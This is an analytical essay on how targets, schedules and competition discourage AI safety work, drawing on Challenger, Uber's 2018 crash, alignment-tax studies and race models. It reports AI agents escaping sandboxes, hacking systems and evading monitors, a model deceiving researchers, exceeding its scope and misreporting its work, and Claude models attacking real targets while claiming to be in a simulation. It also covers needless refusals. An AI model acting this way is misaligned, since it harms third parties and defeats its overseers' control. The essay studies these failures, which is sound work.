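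In September, after testing its safeguards retrospectively, OpenAI said it believed that the ones protecting its public products in July would have prevented the incident. This gives some support to the case for blaming the schedule, since it would mean the company already had an alternative when it ran the original tests. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. That explains why the agents were free to try to hack, since a safeguard that makes a model refuse to hack would ruin a test of hacking ability. It doesn't explain why nobody was watching them closely enough, because a monitor that only watches the model would not ruin the test.

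OpenAI made this claim while preparing to release Astra, when it had an interest in showing that its public products were safe. The claim still makes the emails a stronger example of a discouraged change, because it suggests that better monitoring was feasible. The link from the emails to the break-in remains an inference.

### How uneventful launches weaken caution

In early July, OpenAI's security team treated the outage as a fault to repair, and the evaluations then continued. In her study of the Challenger disaster, Diane Vaughan explains how competent people can come to treat warning signs as routine. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies her idea to AI companies.

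On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the O-ring seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Engineers had seen O-ring erosion after earlier flights and had openly recorded it. But each time the shuttle returned safely, people at NASA took the flight as further evidence that the damage was acceptable. The launch had also slipped several times, which made another delay harder to accept. Engineers used to have to show that a flight was safe before it could launch, but by January 1986 anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers couldn't prove that the seals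 would fail.

The same thing could happen to the company in the testing example. Suppose one model in five has the serious fault, and every fault that testers miss causes a disaster that everyone can see. With two weeks of testing, about 7% of releases end in disaster, compared with 0.4% with eight weeks. A company that tests for two weeks still has a 47% chance of making ten releases in a row without a disaster, compared with 96% for a company that tests for eight.

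Ten quiet releases are therefore only about twice as likely with the long tests as with the short ones. If managers initially thought the short tests were equally likely to be as good as the long ones or twenty times worse, ten quiet releases should raise their confidence that the short tests are as good from 50% to only 67%. In practice, their confidence would probably rise much more, and they would plan for two weeks of testing next time. Two weeks would then be the normal length, and a tester who asked for eight would have to justify the other six.

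### Drift and deliberate calculation

Barkett and colleagues argue that NASA's managers were experienced people who sincerely believed the launch was safe. Vaughan's account differs from the more familiar one, which Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety norm because they decide the profit is worth the risk.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If managers are calculating, a larger penalty should change their decision. Suppose a company would have to pay $10 billion after a disaster. A manager who puts the chance of disaster at 7% has reason to spend up to $700 million to avoid it. But if years of launches without incident have convinced a manager that the chance is one in a million, that manager has reason to spend only $10,000. Doubling the penalty would hardly affect the second manager, who needs better information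 about the risk or a colleague with the authority to stop the launch.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to someone who isn't under pressure to ship, and that managers answer safety objections in writing. They want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, regardless of how earlier ones turned out. They also suggest that, before a release, staff imagine that it has ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have caused it.

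The reply to the two OpenAI employees fits either explanation. The executives may have accepted that the monitoring was poor and decided the release date was worth the risk. Or they may have thought earlier tests had gone well enough that anyone who wanted to slow the next one had to prove it was dangerous. The first can also lead to the second, since people who take a calculated risk several times without harm may stop assessing it.

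### How well the idea fits AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms that they think are already at work in AI companies: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, the weakening of independent oversight, and what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of work keeps information from the people who need it. OpenAI's account of the summer of 2026 contains a good example of this. One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know what those messages meant.

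The evidence that AI companies are drifting is weaker. The paper's historical cases are Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly. They show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster, as the paper acknowledges. An organisation that faced the same pressure but corrected itself in time would rarely attract such an investigation.

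For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on the departures of safety researchers, revisions to safety policies and the limits of benchmarks as evidence of safety. They accept that these would also fit companies that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. To tell learning from drift, they propose looking at what comes before a policy change. Changes that follow new information about safety suggest learning, while policies that become more permissive after moves by competitors suggest drift. After the GPT-4o update failed, OpenAI promised to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch, which looks like learning. A single revision isn't enough to decide, but outsiders could run this test on published policies without waiting for a disaster.

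The comparison with NASA is imperfect in other ways. Engineers can measure how far an O-ring has eroded, but it's often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. AI companies also have no long-established standard for how long to test a model, so a two-week test may not break any rule. The best available standard may be a company's own original plan, but companies seldom publish their plans. AI companies do employ many people who know and write about these dangers, which was less true of NASA in 1986. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the organisation stays the same, but concede this is hard to verify.

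### Two releases that OpenAI delayed

Companies sometimes delay a release to do more safety testing. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) about a week before its planned release. He said the company needed time for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that it could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, roughly three weeks late.

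Two features of this case made delay easier. OpenAI could not withdraw the open-weight model after release, so nobody could argue for releasing it and fixing mistakes later. In April, by contrast, the company had been able to restore an older version of ChatGPT within about a day. OpenAI also planned to give the open-weight model away, so a few weeks' delay probably cost it little revenue.

The second case involved a commercial product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the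 model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

The announcement came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, an awkward time to withdraw a new product. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. On her account, the model had to meet a standard before release, and failing to meet it was enough to stop the launch without proof that the model would cause a disaster.

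OpenAI had reasons to accept this delay that it had lacked in April 2025. Its tests had found a definite fault, so the safety staff had more than a feeling that something was off. It also had new products to sell in the meantime, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. And it had already stopped training its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet.

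Public scrutiny had meanwhile made the risks of a release much easier to see. OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to US government websites and an Australian health database. Two days after the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies. If a new model had exceeded its instructions in public, OpenAI's leaders could have expected immediate blame. The fault was also bad for business, because companies don't want to buy an agent that misreports its own work.

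These circumstances limit how far the case applies to ordinary releases. It shows that OpenAI could give up a release date over a test result, even during intense competition, but not that the company would have done so before the summer's incidents or for a fault that customers would never notice.

### After October 2026

OpenAI's findings during its 11-day training pause, which ended on 1 October, support the testing example's assumption that people who look for longer find more. According to The Tribune, the agents that attacked the company's defences escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times reported that the company's wider review of past activity also found incidents involving many other organisations, more than 100 of which it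 had informed by late October.

On 9 October, OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The researchers dispute this. They say in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been pressing for more industry-wide cooperation on safety and had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control.

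The dispute could affect later releases, although it doesn't concern a release date and outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The researchers fear that the company's statements about them have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, fewer employees will send executives warnings like the one about monitoring, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. It had planned to release an improved Astra in October, so customers got one about two and a half to seven weeks late. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. The timing may reflect the companies' rivalry, or OpenAI may have released the model once its repairs were finished. OpenAI promoted the new model's work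 on slides and spreadsheets, its efficiency and its lead over Anthropic's best model on a test of professional tasks. None of these concerns the fault that stopped GPT-6.1. The fairest way to judge the extra weeks would be to compare the two models on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

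## Evaluation scores and release criteria

A company's usual capability tests quickly show whether a safety change makes a model worse at mathematics or coding. The team sees the benefit of the change only if someone has also built a test for the harm it prevents.

Suppose new training makes a chatbot less likely to encourage delusions but lowers its score on a mathematics test by one point. If the company has no test for encouraging delusions, its table of results will show only the lower mathematics score, and anyone who relies on the table will reject the change.

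### How much capability safety training costs

The capability lost in this way is called the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off to earlier image classifiers, which became less accurate when engineers trained them to resist deliberately misleading images. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss, but recent experiments suggest that the loss depends heavily on the training method.

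In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version of the experiment, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, the responses came from the SafeChain dataset and contained long reasoning about safety. Huang and colleagues then gave the model two mathematics tests and one test of PhD-level multiple-choice questions. They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and used an automatic moderator to count the harmful answers.

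| Stage of training | Average benchmark score | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe, but less capable than it had been before it learned to reason. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, its score fell from 12 correct answers to 4. SafeChain lowered its scores by only 7 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions.

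Reasoning training raised the average benchmark score by 23 points but also more than tripled the share of harmful answers. A team that ran only the benchmarks would have recorded this stage as a complete success and any attempt to repair the damage as a loss.

The loss also varied between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model, lost only 1 point on the PhD-level questions after SafeChain training, perhaps because a related model had produced the SafeChain examples. But its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, so a manager would have been right to reject the change for that model.

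Each safety training run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so nearly all of the downside was lost capability. The method was also crude, because Huang and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, without adding mathematics or other problems to preserve what the model had already learned.

### Safety training with almost no loss

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on safety examples mixed with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. At each training step, it calculates one adjustment to make the model safer and another to improve its reasoning. Where the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning.

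If *s* is the safety adjustment and *r* the reasoning adjustment, the two conflict when their dot product, *s*·*r*, is negative. In that case the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s*·*r* / *r*·*r*) *r*.

For example, let *r* be (1, 0) and *s* be (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so the corrected safety adjustment is (0, 0.8). It no longer works against reasoning and keeps 80% of its original size. Larger steps can still do some damage to reasoning, because the protection is exact only for very small steps.

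Sun and colleagues tested a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on five general benchmarks. Its average score rose from 73.4 before safety training to 73.8 after it, while its average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3. A model half that size fell from 65.5 to 64.8 on the general benchmarks, and its safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. The larger model answered one more AIME question correctly after safety training, which by itself added more to its general average than the total gain, so its general ability probably didn't change. Sun and colleagues were testing their own method, and an independent team might get less impressive results.

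Safety training also had a large side effect that the general benchmarks did not detect. Sun and colleagues gave the smaller model harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. This appears to be the same version that lost less than a point of general ability, since its safety scores are identical. None of the five benchmarks measures needless refusals, so a company using only these benchmarks would have concluded that the safety training had no drawbacks.

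### Which tests can stop a release

Test results matter most when they can stop a release. In early 2025, OpenAI would block a release over malicious use but mostly only tracked hallucination and deception. It therefore ranked malicious use above the other two harms, whether or not anyone intended that.

Suppose a team has time to fix only one of two faults before a release. The first makes the model slightly too helpful to hackers, so the model fails a blocking evaluation. The second makes the model mislead many ordinary users about its work and gives it a poor score on a tracking evaluation. The team will fix the first, because otherwise it can't release the model. That may be the right choice if the hackers could do enormous damage, but the team would make the same choice if the second fault were ten times as harmful. A fault that no test covers, like GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025,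 gets even lower priority than these two.

Practical difficulties partly explain the ranking. An evaluation that can block a release needs a pass mark, and if its results are unreliable, it will hold up good models and let bad ones through. It is fairly easy to check whether a model gives instructions for an attack, but harder to decide how much hallucination is too much or to score a model's personality. The harms that can stop a release therefore tend to be the ones engineers can measure well, which are not necessarily the worst.

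After the April update, OpenAI tried to address this difficulty by promising to block launches, if necessary, on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions. This lets staff stop a release without a failing score. But without a pass mark, the decision depends on the judgement of whoever approves the release, who may also want the model to come out on time.

The best evidence that OpenAI's practice changed is its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over behavioural faults. In early 2025, it had mostly only tracked faults of this kind. This one decision doesn't show that OpenAI now applies an equally firm standard to hallucination or personality, or to routine updates, where the GPT-4o fault appeared.

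### How a threshold becomes a target

If a model needs 95% on a safety test before its release, the team has a strong reason to reach 95%, but much less reason to reach 99% or to find out whether the test misses something. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that companies design their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should try to find as many failures as possible. The paper offers no data on how companies design their tests, so this is an informed opinion. But there are several ways a model can pass a test without being safe enough, even if nobody cheats.

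A model can pass a safety test by chance. Suppose the test has 500 questions and a pass mark of 95%, and a model would give safe answers to 94% of all such questions. It has about a 20% chance of passing. If engineers build five versions of equal quality, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A team that releases whichever version passes will therefore usually release one, although none of the five meets the standard. OpenAI's practice of making many versions and keeping the highest scorers has obvious advantages, but it makes this kind of error more likely unless engineers retest the chosen versions on new questions.

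Training can also improve the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying fault. For comparison with their own method, Sun and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with a standard technique that gave it a single reward for safe responses. The share of safe final answers rose from 85% to 98%, but the score for the safety of the reasoning behind them fell from 38% to 12%. On a release test that looked only at the answers, this model would have passed with a higher score than the original. The same technique improved both scores in the smaller model, so the problem doesn't always arise.

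A stricter test could expose such faults, but proposing one creates two problems for colleagues. Suppose last year's model scored 96% on the old test, and the new model scores 97% on that test but 88% on the stricter one. On a chart that combines the two tests, safety will appear to fall from 96% to 88%, even though the new model may well be safer. To make a fair comparison, the company has to run the stricter test on last year's model too. If that model scores 80%, the company has shown that safety is improving, but it has also learned that a product already on sale fails its new standard.

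A new model may already be finished when the passing score is raised. If 88% becomes a failing score, the team that built the model has to retrain it, even though it would have passed a week earlier.

Companies also have good reasons to keep a test stable. A fixed pass mark makes it harder for managers to relax the standard when a release is running late. If they could change the test before every launch, they might make it easier as often as harder. Companies that want the benefits of both a stable test and an updated one usually keep the old test for comparison and add the new one beside it, which takes more staff time and computing.

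### The behaviour that Anthropic's audits missed

A company can also test a model carefully and still miss something serious. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and it later found a fourth, similar case. In each case, the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

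Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

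The exercises were among those Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. They measure hacking skill by whether the model finds the secret, so the result alone wouldn't show that the model had attacked a real company while looking for it. Anthropic's separate checks for misbehaviour had found milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and the company had published those findings. But it says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

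Anthropic presents this as a gap that it failed to anticipate. If so, the cause was ignorance, whereas the monitoring that OpenAI's employees asked for was a change that was discouraged. Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed valid warnings when checking training environments, but that case is different because a monitor had already found the faults.

The company has since added tests for this behaviour. One is a deliberately misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Others can't be completed without probing the sandbox or breaking out of it. In a simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

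The right pass mark for such a test is unclear. If Anthropic tolerated no harmful actions, both newer models would fail. But they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic says uncertainty about the set-up makes it hard to judge how worrying the 30% is. A new test like this is likely to begin as a tracking evaluation, because nobody can yet say which score should stop a release.

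### Uber's test car and the suppressed brakes

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice between missed dangers and false alarms. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a detailed account of how the car's software responded.

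The car was travelling at 44 mph when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it switched, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency while it checked whether the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, got no alert during that second. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The alarm sounded 0.2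 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in software still under development, but it criticised the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, since a slower impact is less dangerous.

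The delay was only part of the problem. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second of braking. Under that limit, even a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would still have been travelling at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20, which would have brought the speed down to about 27 mph and roughly halved the energy of the impact compared with 39 mph. (This is a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes.)

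Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber eventually fixed the interference by changing its radars' frequency. By December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads, it had also removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was then testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45.

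### Did ride quality influence the design?

The NTSB gives false alarms as Uber's reason for the delay. A 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, reported that Uber also had a target for passenger comfort, which the NTSB doesn't mention. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to think in terms of "rider-experience metrics" and set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a large demonstration at the end of 2018. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* shows that Uber also recorded bad experiences in its Arizona tests.

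Two days after the product team's document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They gave safety as their reason, arguing that a sudden move could cause an accident if nobody was paying attention. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that staff believed the decision was partly meant to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for April 2018. The unit had reason to worry about its future. Matousek summarises New York Times reporting in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* that the unit's cars had been struggling to meet internal goals.

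This case is mixed on the three conditions. The comfort goals alarmed some engineers when they received them, and Uber's later changes show that it had alternatives. But the engineers' email gives a safety reason for the decision, and the only evidence linking it to ride quality is the timing and the accounts of unnamed employees. The timing is weak evidence, because engineers would probably have been discussing such an important change for more than two days. Comfort may have made the decision easier to accept without being the reason for it.

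Other targets may have mattered more. Uber had measured its progress partly by how many miles its cars drove without human help. It later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", since an operator might hesitate to take control if that would make the figures worse. In autumn 2017, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. A second operator might have noticed that the first was watching her phone.

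### Why false alarms should count

The engineers' argument has merit, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash behind it. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Rear-end crashes were a real danger, though the NTSB's figures don't show how many followed a needless stop. A measure of false alarms therefore reflects a risk to people as well as discomfort.

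Needless refusals by a chatbot also do harm, and they can easily outnumber the dangerous requests a safeguard stops. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 105 for each dangerous one it blocks. That many refusals may be justified to prevent a biological attack but would be absurd to prevent rudeness, yet safety tests can include harms that small. Huang and colleagues, for example, treated a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful. After SafeChain training, the model still offered vulgar words but could no longer give the correct one.

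A company is therefore right to count false alarms, but it also has to count the dangers it misses. Sun and colleagues measured both for several ways of training the smaller model. In the table, a higher safety score means the model handled more of the dangerous requests safely.

| Safety training | Needless refusals | Safety score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
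| STAR-1, another published dataset | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| The same method, with harmless requests added | 22.3% | 96.1 |

If a company judged its staff only on needless refusals, they would choose SafeChain and release a model that mishandled about four dangerous requests in ten. If it judged them only on safety, they would choose a model that refused nearly half of the harmless requests in this test, though the rate would be much lower in ordinary use because the test consists of requests that sound dangerous. The last method in the table beats STAR-1 on both measures, but staff would have little reason to look for it if the company counted only one.

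Better technology can reduce both kinds of error at once. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. From that distance, the car could have stopped with about a third of the braking force that Uber allowed, sparing any passenger and the driver behind an emergency stop. But Uber took months to improve the software. Engineers who need fewer false alarms before a demonstration can get them faster by making the car respond to less of what it detects.

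## How competition strengthens or weakens the incentive

Targets can discourage safety changes even in a company that has no rivals. The fourth premise is that rivals strengthen this effect, because a company that has them loses more when it produces less or takes longer. *Competitive pressure* is the loss of customers, revenue or technical lead that a company expects if it slows down. In some economic models this pressure makes companies cut back on safety, but in others it makes them spend more on safety or wait longer before launching a product.

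Competitive pressure also poses the greatest threat to safety work that doesn't help a company win, as Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, has pointed out. A company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to stop it deleting customers' files, since customers who lost files would soon leave for a rival. It gains much less by checking whether the assistant could help a stranger attack a hospital, because the hospital isn't its customer. Competition is less of a threat to work on preventing model theft, since a stolen model could help a rival catch up.

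### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

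A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. When *μ* is small, the teams have similar capabilities, so a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

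*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster the formulas give when *e* is 0.5.

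| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 5, two teams | *μ* = 5, five teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

In a model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually add to the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information about capabilities never made the race safer.

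When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses a safety level of *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to overtake if *s* is more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader keeps *s* at or below that level. With *e* = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, but one ahead by 0.5 can be completely safe.

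These results depend on the assumptions that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that every precaution slows a team down. But AI companies release one model after another, share the market and can recover from a late launch, so the results apply much better to a race towards one decisive system than to a monthly chatbot update. Some precautions, like repairing a broken training task, may even speed a company up.

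### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the risk of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

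The result also depends on market size. Below a critical size, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

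Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200, and otherwise the first firm to build it gains 100. The expected value of building it is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But if a rival is going ahead, a firm that stays out still expects to lose 80. Joining with an even chance of winning adds an expected gain of 30, which reduces the expected loss to 50. Joining is therefore worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a catastrophe above 52%, even though both firms would be better off if neither raced.

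More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, because each firm has enough to spend on both safety and research. This matters for AI companies because their safety work often uses the same chips as their research. OpenAI's monitoring, for example, uses extra computing power. Other safety work, such as rewriting the rules for dismissing a warning, takes few chips, so this trade-off affects it less.

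The main results assume that arriving first is enormously valuable. If customers move easily between several good models, a firm may lose little by arriving second, so it has less reason to neglect safety.

### How strong the contest would have to be

Gan (2026) models a race between three AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies split their computing power between customers, safety and research. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to reach the end, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the research limit that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

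Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies go this fast, but not whether it does.

The fear of losing the prize would have to be very strong to explain why a racing company refuses to delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, in which a total of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total by 0.083. Without a contest, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, about one-eleventh as much, even though it would still prefer early profits to late ones and ignore the danger to its rivals.

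Companies might go too fast even without competing for a prize, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan separates this cause from competition for the prize and finds that competition accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Both figures are averages, because competition's share depends on which cause one removes first. When the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed behaviour.

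Gan's survey of earlier work also casts doubt on the idea that competitors are safer when they know less about each other. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when they can't see each other's capabilities. This plausibly differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result because the teams in their model make one choice and can't react later. Companies that can watch each other for years have a chance to reward restraint, which they lose if they keep their capabilities secret.

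In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants racing an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The size of the effect may not carry over to companies, because participants in a simplified game don't have investors or a safety team. Its direction fits what OpenAI did late in 2025, when its leaders declared "Code Orange" and then "code red" as they thought rivals were gaining on them.

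### Launching first, or letting a rival take the risk

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, look at when companies launch a product rather than how they build it. In their model, two companies each have an AI system that might be unsafe. Each can launch now and learn from experience whether its system is safe, or test it privately and launch later. Launching early wins a larger market share, because users supply data that improves the system and find switching inconvenient.

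Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns its maker 1 per period if the maker has no rival, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5 before the maker withdraws it. A company with no rival that launches at once expects to lose 0.1 in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1). It would therefore wait one period to run a test that always detects an unsafe system.

When a company has a rival, launching first gives it 70% of the market instead of half if both systems prove safe. If the two systems' faults are unrelated, the chance that both are safe is 64%. Launching first then gains the company 0.64 × 0.2, or 0.128, which is more than the 0.1 it loses. The rival has the same incentive. If both launch early, they end up with the same market shares as if both had waited, but each loses 0.05 on average. Their users are also exposed to the unsafe systems that a test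 would have caught.

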